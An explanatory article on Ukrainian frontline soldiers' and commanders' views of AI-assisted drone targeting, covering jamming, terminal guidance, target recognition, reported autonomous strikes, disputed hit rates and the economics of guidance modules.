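# Ukrainian frontline soldiers' views on drone autonomy and AI targeting

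## How jamming led to drones that finish an attack alone

Small attack drones are among the main weapons of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Soldiers steer most of them by radio, using video from a camera on the drone. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that these piloted drones cause most of the wounds on the battlefield. Radio links are easy to jam, and both armies have become good at it, so Ukrainian crews increasingly use software that follows a target the pilot has marked and finishes the attack alone. Other software searches the drone's video for possible targets, and one Ukrainian drone maker has described a test in which the weapons themselves chose whom to attack. Drone crews and their commanders disagree about how much of this work a machine should do, and about whether a person still controls an attack after the radio link is lost.

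### How a pilot loses the drone

The main weapon in this subject is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot wears goggles that show what the drone's camera sees, and steers with a hand-held controller. Both the pilot's commands and the drone's video are sent by radio. A pilot often works beside a navigator, who compares the picture with a digital map, while a surveillance drone watches the area from above. Most FPV drones carry an explosive charge and blow up on impact, so a pilot who loses the radio link in the last seconds before impact usually loses both the drone and the target.

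Jamming is the most common cause. A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies that carry the commands and the video. The picture breaks up, the drone stops responding, and it often crashes. The New York Times found that jammers had become standard equipment around command bunkers and artillery positions, and that crews also mounted them on tanks, rocket launchers and air-defence systems. Noise from a jammer beside the target gets stronger as the drone approaches, so it does the most harm at the end of the flight, when the pilot has to steer most precisely.

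In summer 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained that Russian forces had placed jammers along the front line, so pilots struggled to keep the link to their drones from launch onwards (Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, 2025). Software that takes over only near the target is of little use against these jammers, because the pilot must first get the drone that far.

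Pilots also lose the link where nobody is jamming. The radio signals that carry the video need a fairly clear path, and beyond a certain distance hills or the curve of the Earth block them. This limit, called the radio horizon, is closer when the drone flies lower. A drone high up may have a clear path back to its pilot, but it has to descend to hit a vehicle, and on the way down it can drop behind a ridge or a line of trees.

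One way to avoid jamming is to do without radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the commands and video, so neither jamming nor terrain can block them. Armies have guided munitions by wire for decades, and the Institute for the Study of War attributed the drones' success partly to the simplicity of the idea. Russian forces began causing Ukraine serious difficulty with these drones in mid-2024, and Ukraine then had to catch up. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is one force among several, but it includes some of the country's best-known drone units.

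Fibre-optic cable solves only part of the jamming problem. It limits the drone's range, the drone has to carry the spool, and the cable trails across whatever lies below. But the pilot can see the target, steer and turn away right up until impact. A pilot who relies on software to get past a jammer may have to give up that control.

### An attack from the operator's seat

Terminal guidance is software that flies the last part of an attack towards a target the pilot has already marked. Journalists and manufacturers also call it "last-mile targeting". The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes one widely distributed version, Underdog, a small module that attaches to other companies' drones. The physicist Nazar Bigun co-founded NORDA in 2024, after frontline pilots told him and his colleagues that fewer and fewer of their drones were reaching their targets.

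With Underdog, the pilot takes off and flies by hand for nearly the whole route, as with any FPV drone. Near the target, the pilot moves a square white cursor over an object on the screen, such as a building or a car. A small window in the corner shows a steadied close-up so the pilot can check what the cursor covers. The pilot then chooses "pixel lock", NORDA's name for target lock. The word "ENGAGE" appears in a red banner and thin cross-hairs settle on the object. The software then steers, so the pilot can let go of the controller while the drone dives and corrects its course, even if the object moves.

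As long as the radio link holds, the pilot can still watch the dive and stop it. The New York Times reported on a trial in western Ukraine where Janusz, a test pilot for the company NORDA, sent an unarmed drone after a black S.U.V. Twice he locked the drone on the car and lifted his hands, and twice he took back control just before it hit. Janusz had been a volunteer combat medic before he joined the company, but he was flying as an employee. The conditions were also easy for the software, with daylight, a slow car on its own, and no branches or power lines in the way.

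Lipa, a pilot, and Bober, his navigator, serve in the 13th Khartia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard. (Ukrainian security rules allow reporters to name soldiers only by first name or call sign.) A surveillance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone team in some abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka, and Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary attack drones that another pilot sent there. Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bober checked the camera picture against the map and agreed they had found the right building. Lipa flicked a switch, and the drone began to descend on its own. The signal failed on the way down, but the drone kept going and exploded against an outside wall. A second drone filmed the hit. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone, though Lipa expected the Russian team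 to move.

The two men made their decision while they could still see the building. After the signal failed, they had no picture from the Bumblebee and could not call it back. An abort command has to travel over the same link that the jammer targets, so a pilot is most likely to lose the ability to abort in the attacks for which crews want terminal guidance.

How long this period lasts depends partly on how far from the target the pilot can lock. Early Underdog modules could fly the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software could fly the last 2,000. At, say, 100 kilometres an hour, a drone would cover 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in a little over a minute. The longer distance lets the pilot hand over control well before the drone reaches the jammer, but it also leaves more time for something to change at the target after the pilot has lost the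 picture.

A demonstration in October 2026 followed much the same steps. In a field outside Kyiv, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed a reporter its Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes how a pilot, "Professor", steered the drone towards an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. After a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock, Professor let go of the stick and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. "Stab", who heads the company's test and integration team, said that humans select the target. Although both men used call signs, as soldiers do, they worked for the manufacturer. Their account is good evidence of how the product works, but not of what frontline crews think of it.

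The Ukrainian state has tested such systems on a larger scale. In a trial that LB.ua (2026) reported in September, seven companies each had to send a drone two kilometres, acquire a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controller. A company passed if its drone hit at least twice in three attempts. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase. But manufacturers and soldiers give very different figures for how often such drones hit in combat.

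### Three grades of autonomy

In everything described so far, a person picks the target and the software follows it without having to identify it. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the technique to the focus tracking in a decent camera: the drone will head for whatever the pilot marks, whether a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher.

A further level of autonomy adds target recognition. The software searches the video for objects that resemble those in its training footage, usually draws a box around each, and leaves the operator to choose. The Bumblebee, made by Perennial Autonomy, has this function. A source close to the company told the defence publisher Janes that the software identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from", and that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection (Rozouvan, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee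 V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, April 2026). A person still approves each attack, but the software influences which targets that person considers, because it draws attention to some objects and may not flag others.

The highest grade of autonomy is machine target selection, in which the weapon chooses what to attack and no human approves the target. There is little public evidence that Ukraine has used it. A June 2026 report described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, around the middle of 2024. Ten drones in what the report called "Terminator mode" reportedly killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy, a figure from the Ukrainian drone industry, as saying that the operator had no connection to the drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". The test seems to have been a single mission. Small Wars Journal's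 *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) called it the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat, "if confirmed". The named witness is a manufacturer, and an account from a soldier who took part would carry more weight.

Outsiders cannot always tell which grade a weapon belongs to. The Hornet, also from Perennial Autonomy, is a winged attack drone that Ukrainian units use against vehicles and supply routes far behind the front. In *American Hornet*, an article for the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, Shumlianskyi (2026) writes that on-screen prompts show the operator what types of target the drone has detected, and the operator decides which one to attack. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, however, told France 24's Observers team that the Hornet can select its own target even without a connection to the pilot (*How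 a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, Modern Ghana, 2026).

Neither account is conclusive. Shumlianskyi relied on Russian studies of wreckage and on press reports, and Barros said the precise role of AI in the drone was unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to tell France 24 how the drone is piloted. The company's stated opposition to autonomous target selection supports Shumlianskyi's version, but it comes from an unnamed source with an interest in the matter. Investigators can tell from wreckage whether a drone carries a processor able to recognise a truck, but not whether a person approved the attack.

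Machine target selection is also narrower than full autonomy, in which one weapon navigates, searches, selects and strikes with no human involved after launch. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts. It concluded in April 2026 that no such weapon existed, although each function was available separately and spreading. If the report about Chasiv Yar, published two months later, is accurate, that conclusion has at least one exception.

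### What Ukrainians mean by "autonomous"

In everyday usage, Ukrainians do not distinguish between these grades. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington based her 2025 study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She found that Ukrainian law and policy did not define "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system", and that the military used "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". She contrasts this with the United States, where a Defense Department directive reserves "autonomous weapon system" for a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

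A Ukrainian commander who wants "more autonomous systems" may want weapons that choose their own targets, drones with target lock, or simply more machines and fewer soldiers at the front. Replacing soldiers with machines doesn't require autonomy. Bondar describes an operation in December 2024 in which Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. It was the first attack of its kind, and people steered the machines by remote control.

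Official language can mislead in the same way. In its account of the September 2026 trial, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote that the drones had to hit the target "in fully autonomous mode". The ministry explained that this meant the pilot took their hands off the controls, and that a human still makes the decision to strike. Under the American definition, a drone that only flies itself to a target that a person has chosen would not count as an autonomous weapon.

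The term "AI" is no more exact. The Kyiv Independent noted that people in the Ukrainian arms trade often use it to mean "autonomy", and Bondar told the newspaper that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk. A speaker's description of what the pilot does, and when the pilot stops doing it, is a better guide than either word.

### How common each grade is

Ukrainian forces began buying these systems on a small scale. By Bondar's figures, they started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army had yet used drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and that both had turned to fibre-optic drones while the software matured.

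These numbers have risen a good deal since mid-2025. By the end of that year, NORDA Dynamics alone had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 Underdog modules. Ukraine produced 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025), so the modules would have equipped fewer than 2 per cent of them. Other companies sell similar systems, so the true share with target lock was higher, but The New York Times still described drones under full human control as "far more abundant". The Kyiv Independent, however, calls AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly in the form of last-mile targeting. Perhaps the feature was by then easy to obtain for most models but still missing from most of the drones that crews flew, though the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

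Evidence from 2026 points to rapid growth in the use of AI guidance. The Ministry of Defence said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. That can still be a small share of all strikes if the starting number was low, and the figure covers hits, not drones delivered. The Fourth Law's drone alone was in use with dozens of units by October. *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*, published in May by Forces News, a British broadcaster for the armed forces, described "growing evidence" that Ukraine was using AI on a large scale to help its pilots. Target lock had therefore become an ordinary tool in many units by late 2026, though nothing published shows that most attacks depended on it.

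Drones that propose targets to an operator have also moved beyond the experimental stage. Perennial Autonomy had sent tens of thousands of Bumblebees to Ukraine by April 2026, though Janes' source did not say over what period. In September a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of those strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). If Barros is right about the Hornet, some of these attacks may have involved no human choice of target. The totals are small beside the 7 million drones forecast in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, but the Hornet can reach targets that a short-range FPV drone cannot.

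There is no comparable count for machine target selection. The public record on the Ukrainian side includes the reported test in 2024, the unresolved question about the Hornet, and a "mothership" drone that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital transformation minister, announced in May 2025 that the state defence platform Brave1 had tested the mothership in battle and that the drone could find, identify and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War reported the announcement but considered the drone's degree of autonomy unclear. The same paper describes a Russian drone, launched in test groups of two to six, that reportedly selects its own targets and strikes without an operator's authorisation. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press in April 2026 that both armies already had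 the capability but did not yet use it widely. He expected adoption to increase within 18 months.

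## The case operators make for terminal guidance

Pilots who welcome terminal guidance usually cite a particular attack in which the software guided the drone to a target they could see but could not reach by flying it themselves. Jamming is the best-known reason, but crews, commanders and officials also mention distance, moving vehicles, the shortage of trained pilots and the danger of working near the front. The pilots mostly describe software that finishes an attack they have chosen, but some of these reasons would also support a weapon with more autonomy.

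### Getting past the jammer

For example, in the attack near Borysivka, jammers had already stopped two piloted drones. Lipa and Bober's Bumblebee lost its signal too, but its software let it carry on without one.

The price of the lost drones mattered less than the failure to hit the warehouses, because any Russian drone team inside could keep attacking Ukrainian soldiers. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts the cheapest attack drones at about $400.

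One hit after two failures is weak evidence of how well the software works in general. Lipa flew a different model from the drones that failed, which another pilot had flown, and a warehouse is a large, stationary target. Pilots and manufacturers dispute how often such attacks succeed, but the crew's argument does not depend on a high success rate. They only needed a better chance than a piloted drone had against the same jammers, and after two failures a piloted drone's chance looked small.

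Crews can also get past jammers with fibre-optic drones. By Vivdych's figures, Lipa and Bober's force, the National Guard, now relies mainly on cable rather than software. In Ukrinform's *Drones to independently identify targets due to AI*, Madiar, who led the drone regiment known as Madiar's Birds, said the military was bringing fibre optics and AI to the front at the same time. He said both were still fairly limited, but that it was only a matter of time before they spread.

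### Reaching distant targets

Mex, a 31-year-old pilot in Ukraine's 58th Separate Rifle Brigade, values terminal guidance because it helps him hit distant targets. Describing a recent attack on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, he told Reuters, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it" (Pavlov and Hunder, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

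A long flight gives the enemy more time to jam the drone. At 100 kilometres an hour, 20 kilometres takes 12 minutes. The drone is also more likely to drop below the radio horizon when it dives. Radio engineers estimate the greatest distance at which two aerials can reach each other over smooth ground, in kilometres, as roughly

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the aerials in metres. If the pilot's aerial stands two metres high and the drone is 20 kilometres away, the signal fails when the drone comes down to about 12 metres. In a 45-degree dive at 100 kilometres an hour, the pilot would lose less than the last second. But if a ridge or a wood along the way raised the limit to 100 metres, the drone would have to fly the last five seconds alone, even with nobody jamming it.

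Mex did not say whether jamming or terrain would have stopped him. His claim is a pilot's judgement, since he did not try the attack without the software. It is plausible, though, because both problems get worse with distance and do the most harm near the target.

Some units solve the same problem by keeping the pilot connected to the drone. In Farrell (2026), *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, a crew member of the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment, call sign Honey Badger, praises new drones that "don't lose signal". He was preparing the Zozulia, a propeller-driven attack drone the size of a small car. A crew launches it from a catapult, and a pilot anywhere in Ukraine can then fly it over satellite internet. For two smaller weapons, the regiment uses a reconnaissance drone to relay the radio signal from high above the ground.

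These methods don't replace terminal guidance on an ordinary FPV drone. A Zozulia is far too large to do an FPV's job. Even the Hornet, which carries a satellite terminal and which Farrell prices at around $5,000, costs about 12 times as much as the cheapest attack drones. But Honey Badger's enthusiasm shows that a crew wants a drone that reaches its target, and some crews can get one without giving up control of the last part of the flight.

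### Hitting vehicles that move

A pilot attacking a moving vehicle has to judge where it will be at impact, often from video that is breaking up. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres a second. It moves more than its own length if the picture freezes for half a second, and more than 50 metres if the pilot loses the picture for the last five seconds. A drone that held its course for those five seconds would miss.

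With terminal guidance, the drone can keep correcting its course after the pilot's screen goes blank. Mex described a system that does somewhat more than follow a patch of the image. It has a "memory bank" of things such as cars and motorcycles, he said, and if he places his marker while the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the system adjusts to the car.

At that distance a car fills only about a tenth of a degree of the camera's view, so a pilot would struggle to put the marker exactly on it. Mex's drone therefore seems to combine target lock with some target recognition, with Mex deciding which car to attack and the software finding its exact position in the picture. This makes the lock more useful and means that two of the grades of autonomy can overlap in a single weapon.

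Not every system could hit moving vehicles in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported in September that the drones "can't hit moving trucks yet", two months before Mex's account appeared. Both may be right, since Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, and people in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needed work and that its performance varied with conditions. A year later, most of the drones in the state trial passed a test against a moving target, so there is now more evidence that terminal guidance helps against moving vehicles than when Mex gave that reason.

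A more recent comment describes AI finding a target as well as following it. *Found it, hit it…* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026), a Radio Svoboda report on how Ukrainian forces use AI on the battlefield, quotes an unnamed speaker in its introduction who calls the software "super". The speaker says that you may not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and is already aiming at it with a little square.

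The speaker in the Radio Svoboda report is praising target recognition, software that detects things before a person does, whereas Mex wanted help reaching something he had already spotted himself. Such software could matter a good deal when a camouflaged vehicle is only a few dark pixels beside a tree line. The quotation doesn't make clear who decides to attack once the square appears. The phrase "now without an operator" in the report's title could describe an attack with no human approval, but it fits equally well with a drone that flies the last stretch alone.

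### Too few pilots

Steering a fast drone into a small target takes practice, and terminal guidance takes over this part of the flight. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, drawing on an interview with the CSIS researcher Bondar, reports that Ukraine's new AI drones require only about 30 minutes of training.

Half an hour is a believable time for an existing pilot to learn the target lock, but not for a recruit to become a drone pilot, because the pilot still flies most of the route by hand. The larger benefit would be that an average pilot could complete an attack that used to need a very good one. The lock would also help a good pilot who is tired or has a poor video picture.

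Ukraine has strong reasons to make do with less practised pilots. In *'We don't have infantry'*, Livingstone (2026) reported that commanders described brigades at half strength or worse. Units at the front often have 50 to 60 per cent of the people they should have, and some have 30 per cent. In some places, no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of the front. Analysts whom Livingstone cites estimate that the army is 300,000 people short.

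These figures cover the whole army, and a brigade short of infantry is not necessarily short of drone pilots. But Ukraine has replaced much of its missing infantry with drones, so it needs more pilots and has to find them in the same understrength army. Dignitas Ukraine, a volunteer group that trains soldiers to use ground robots, says drone pilot training is not keeping up with the need at the front.

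One response is to let a single pilot manage several drones. Normally each drone in a group needs its own pilot, and navigators and coordinators support the pilots. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer takes over much of this work by planning the routes, timing the attack and giving each drone a role, such as scouting or bombing. If one drone runs low on power or the enemy disables it, the software changes the plan for the others. According to Dignitas Ukraine, a mission that used to need nine people can now run with three: a pilot, a navigator and a coordinator.

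The saving should grow with the size of the group, because each extra drone would otherwise need another pilot. Swarmer has tested its software with up to 25 drones. However, the figures of nine and three come from a supporter of the technology describing a company's product, and they do not show how often crews of three fly such missions in combat, or with what results.

Group control requires fewer pilots, but it also reduces the attention a human can give to each target. When Lipa attacked the warehouse, he had one drone to watch, and Bober checked the building with him. A pilot with ten drones approaching ten targets within a minute would have six seconds for each decision. The pilot could instead approve all the targets before the attack began, but some of those decisions would be several minutes old when the drones arrived.

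### Crews as targets

Drone crews work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them, and Russia formed a special unit, Rubicon, whose tasks include finding and attacking Ukrainian drone operators. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a single week, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, aerials and communications equipment. The article does not name either brigade or give the number of operators in the first, so these figures show how bad losses can get rather than what is usual.

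Travelling to a position is dangerous too. Lyutiy commands a drone unit called the "Hornets" (unrelated to the American drone of that name). In Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas*, he shows a reporter photographs of burnt-out pickup trucks. Drones had destroyed 14 of his unit's vehicles near Pokrovsk in a short time. "We try not to drive to the positions anymore," he said, but somebody still has to take equipment to the crews. A wounded operator may also wait a long time for a doctor, since evacuation from the front takes between 24 and 72 hours, according to The Cipher Brief.

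It is less obvious how much terminal guidance helps with any of this. A crew that uses target lock still has to bring its drones within range, launch them and stay in radio contact for most of the flight. The software could help indirectly. If more drones hit, the crew needs fewer of them for the same number of targets and makes fewer trips to fetch them. If the drone can finish an attack from behind a hill, the pilot also has more choice of sheltered positions.

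Distance protects crews more directly. Honey Badger, who spent years flying smaller drones much nearer the front, told Farrell that "the work itself" is now much better "at a distance". Madiar made a similar point, apparently about fibre-optic drones. He said they still need a pilot, but the pilot can work from a better-protected place. Neither man was describing software that takes over the attack.

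In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov, then digital transformation minister and later defence minister, gives the hunt for operators as a reason to first make remote control as common as possible and then "eventually implement autonomy". He wanted operators to be able to fly drones at the front from any city in the country. Fedorov is an official, and his plan goes further than anything Honey Badger or Madiar asked for, but he describes the same danger.

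### Which reasons support going further

The soldiers who praise these drones say that they make the choices themselves. Lipa and Bober chose the building, and Mex said that he sets the point to which the system adjusts. Their reports of success are therefore evidence for software that carries out a pilot's decision. They don't show whether the soldiers would support or oppose machine target selection, because both accounts concern a weapon the pilot was already using, and liking that weapon is compatible with any opinion about the next one.

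Ukraine's stated policy is also that a human, not AI, must make any decision to strike, Pavlov and Hunder report. The Ministry of Defence wants machine vision and AI on every drone at the front, according to ForUA's *AI has begun to control drones on the battlefield* (2026). The ministry can meet this goal without letting any weapon choose its own target. In August 2026 soldiers could choose from 46 machine vision and AI products on the state's online marketplace, including modules for terminal guidance and target recognition.

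The difficulty of hitting moving vehicles gives little support to autonomy beyond terminal guidance, because once the pilot has marked a truck, the drone only needs to follow it. Jamming near the target also gives little support, because the pilot can choose the target before the drone reaches the jammed area.

Terminal guidance doesn't solve jamming along the whole route, because a pilot who loses the picture soon after launch can't lock onto a target. Machine vision can already help a drone navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, so the drone could reach the right area alone, but no pilot could mark a target when it arrived. The crew could give it a fixed place to hit, such as a bridge or a known bunker. Against vehicles that may have moved since they were last seen, the drone would have to choose a target itself or come back unused. A pilot who accepts terminal guidance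 because of jamming may therefore face a harder question when the jamming gets worse, which is whether to let the drone choose its own target.

The shortage of pilots leads in the same direction more gradually. Target lock reduces the skill a pilot needs, and group control reduces the number of pilots needed. Once software does the flying, the pilot's main remaining work is to check and approve each target. If a commander then wants more attacks from the same number of people, the need for approval will limit how many they can carry out. The danger to crews is a weaker reason to move in that direction, since a pilot in a distant city is safe from Rubicon and can still approve every attack as long as the connection holds.

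Speed matters most for interceptor drones, which may face many incoming drones at once. Pilots of ordinary attack drones have less reason to cite it. The Cipher Brief says the Ukrainian interceptor Octopus is designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a human approving each attack, because waiting for approval during a mass raid could lead to more deaths. An incoming attack drone has no one on board, and an interceptor that waits too long will fail to stop it. Lipa and Bober, by contrast, had time to compare the camera picture with a map, and there may have been people inside the building they chose.

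## Why some pilots and commanders doubt the technology

Some soldiers who have tried this software doubt it for practical rather than moral reasons. They say it does not yet work well enough, because it overlooks targets or loses them among trees, and that a module can cost more than it is worth.

### What the sceptics have seen

In April 2026 an officer of the Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military, told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. He said developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, but it "still misses quite a lot of stuff". The officer spoke anonymously and gave no figures, but he was not selling a product. He thought better results were "just a matter of time". Such failures would matter a great deal for a drone that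 searched for targets alone, but they do not affect a pilot who uses only target lock, because the pilot has already found the target.

Heorhii Volkov commands Yasni Ochi, a drone unit in the 13th Khartia Brigade. In September 2025 he told Euromaidan Press that trees confuse recognition software and that it can mistake a puddle with a metallic sheen for a vehicle. Such software typically scores how closely each object resembles, say, a truck, and marks only the objects that score above a threshold. If developers lower the threshold, the software misses fewer trucks under branches but marks more puddles as trucks. To reduce both errors at once, they need better training data or a better camera.

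Volkov's team once sent long-range drones with AI targeting after a hidden vehicle in Kharkiv region, but switched the AI on only after the first hit. He said such systems were most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see.

A captain who brings new technology into the same brigade told The New York Times that weapons able to find, rank and pursue many kinds of target without people were still a long way off. He compared the work ahead to climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building: "We are inside the building but only on the first floor." He and other technicians also said that the AI-enhanced weapons they already had were often "brittle", could do only a few things and were less accurate than a skilled pilot. He made an exception for the Bumblebee, which he called one of the only drones in Ukraine that was "ready out of the box". His colleague Serhii rated it the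 best of 15 systems he had tested.

Similar doubts had appeared in March 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, a summary of an article by the technology writer David Hambling, attributes mixed results to "frontline commanders" but quotes only one, "Michael", who commands the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit. His unit had tried the software a couple of times, and he called the results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only to targets that stood out clearly from the background, which made summer especially difficult. Michael still saw a use for it against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

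Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Separate Mechanized Brigade, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" in September 2025. His unit had also tested it, and he said it struggled to follow a vehicle over uneven ground.

### Where the software struggles

Many of these failures begin with the camera. "Jack", who programs AI drones for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that a successful lock often depends on how many pixels the target fills. If a cheap camera produces a picture 640 pixels wide and covers a 120-degree view, a five-metre car seen from the side is about three pixels wide at 500 metres and about 15 at 100 metres. The software therefore gets very little detail until late in the flight. A pilot sees the same poor picture but usually has a navigator, who can use a surveillance drone's video to tell the pilot where to look.

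Better cameras cost more, especially thermal ones, which work in the dark. In late 2025 the Bumblebee had no night camera and flew only by day. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he writes that few of the drones had night vision, although it was dark for 14 hours a day in winter, and that those that did cost twice as much as the basic model.

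Weather affects the camera too. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in which light rain blurred the lens of an attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The drone eventually corrected itself without the operators intervening and found the target car, but many AI-equipped drones lack the battery life for such a delay. Snow changes how the ground looks, and software that has not been trained on snowy footage may fail to recognise what lies on it.

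Russian forces also try to deceive the software. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, they put tyres on their aircraft and painted them differently so that they would no longer match the images stored in a drone's memory. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS lists decoys among the most pressing difficulties for target recognition, but reports in the same study that AI can pick out decoys that fool the human eye. Both can be true if the software detects the kind of decoy in its training footage but misses other kinds.

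A more powerful computer would help with some of this, but it adds weight and uses more electricity, so the drone must carry less explosive or fly a shorter distance. Developers therefore have to fit their software onto small, cheap boards.

A drone that locks on to its target may still fail to destroy it. Operators told CSIS that they expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius". It will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin. With the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak spot, but only while the radio link lasts.

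### What the hit rates measure

Manufacturers report hit rates that suggest these problems matter little. A sales pamphlet that The New York Times obtained credits the Bumblebee with an "over 70-percent direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance". DroneXL (2026), a trade site, takes its figure from the same pamphlet, so both reports rest on a single claim by the maker. Other developers claim about 80 per cent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent with his products, but called those results preliminary.

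Estimates for human pilots vary even more. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who told Reuters in summer 2024 that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, says AI has raised accuracy from the same range to around 80 per cent, but does not say who measured it. Michael said a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment could also reach the developers' 80 per cent.

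| Hit rate | Which drones | Who supplied the figure | What counted as a hit | Launches left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | Bumblebee with terminal guidance | The maker | A "direct hit" | Unknown |
| About 80% | FPV drones with AI | Developers | Unknown | Unknown |
| 80%, up from 20% | FPV drones with The Fourth Law's products | The company's founder, citing one brigade | Hitting the "end target" | Unknown |
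| 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Drones with autonomous navigation | CSIS, from interviews | Landing within a "reasonable radius" | Unknown |
| 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Cheap piloted FPV drones | Operators, speaking to CSIS | "Success", undefined | Unknown |
| 30–50% | Piloted drones | An unnamed official | Unknown | Unknown |
| About 80% | Piloted FPV drones, skilled pilot | Michael, from experience | Unknown | Unknown |
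| 43% | One team's piloted FPV drones | Jajcay, from his own count | Hitting the right target and exploding | Missions the team declined |

Jajcay's count is the only one here with a clear definition of success, and the rate changes considerably with the definition. His team hit the intended target and the charge exploded in 43 per cent of sorties. In about another 10 per cent, the drone hit but the charge failed, so counting all hits would give a rate of about 53 per cent. Including missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming lowered the rate to between 20 and 30 per cent.

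Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the team's sorties. Leaving those out and counting the duds as hits would give 53 out of 69, or 77 per cent. A team with no AI could therefore have advertised a hit rate close to the developers' figures. There is no evidence that the developers counted this way, but a hit rate for terminal guidance could easily leave out every drone that crashed before its pilot locked onto a target.

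The same record suggests that the team's rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent if the software had saved every drone that enemy jammers brought down, and each had then hit and exploded. To reach 80 per cent by Jajcay's definition, the software would also have had to prevent some of the crashes and misses with other causes. But the record covers only one team in one area, and most of the team's targets had already been struck by another weapon.

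Russian figures are also hard to interpret. Modern Ghana reported that a Russian Telegram channel put the Hornet's success rate above 80 per cent. The channel has no obvious reason to flatter a Ukrainian weapon, but Russian observers mostly see the drones that arrive and probably miss many that fail on the way.

### When a guidance module pays for itself

Crews often have to choose between improving a drone and buying another. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits 20 per cent of the time, so each hit costs $2,500. Adding a $200 guidance module raises the price to $700, and the drone must hit 28 per cent of the time to break even. If it hits half the time, the cost per hit falls to $1,400.

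In general, if a drone costs D, a module costs M and the pilot's hit rate without the module is p, the crew breaks even at a hit rate of

p × (D + M) / D.

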